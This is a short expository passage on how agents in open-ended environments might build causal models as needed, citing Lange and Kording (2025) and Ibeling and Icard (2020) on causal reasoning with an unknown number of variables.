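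Agents that browse the web, write their own tools or recruit other agents have no complete list of variables. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people cope with open-ended environments by building new causal models as they need them, and that machine-learning systems in similar settings could benefit from doing the same. They cite Ibeling and Icard (2020), who give formal rules for causal reasoning when the number of variables is unknown.
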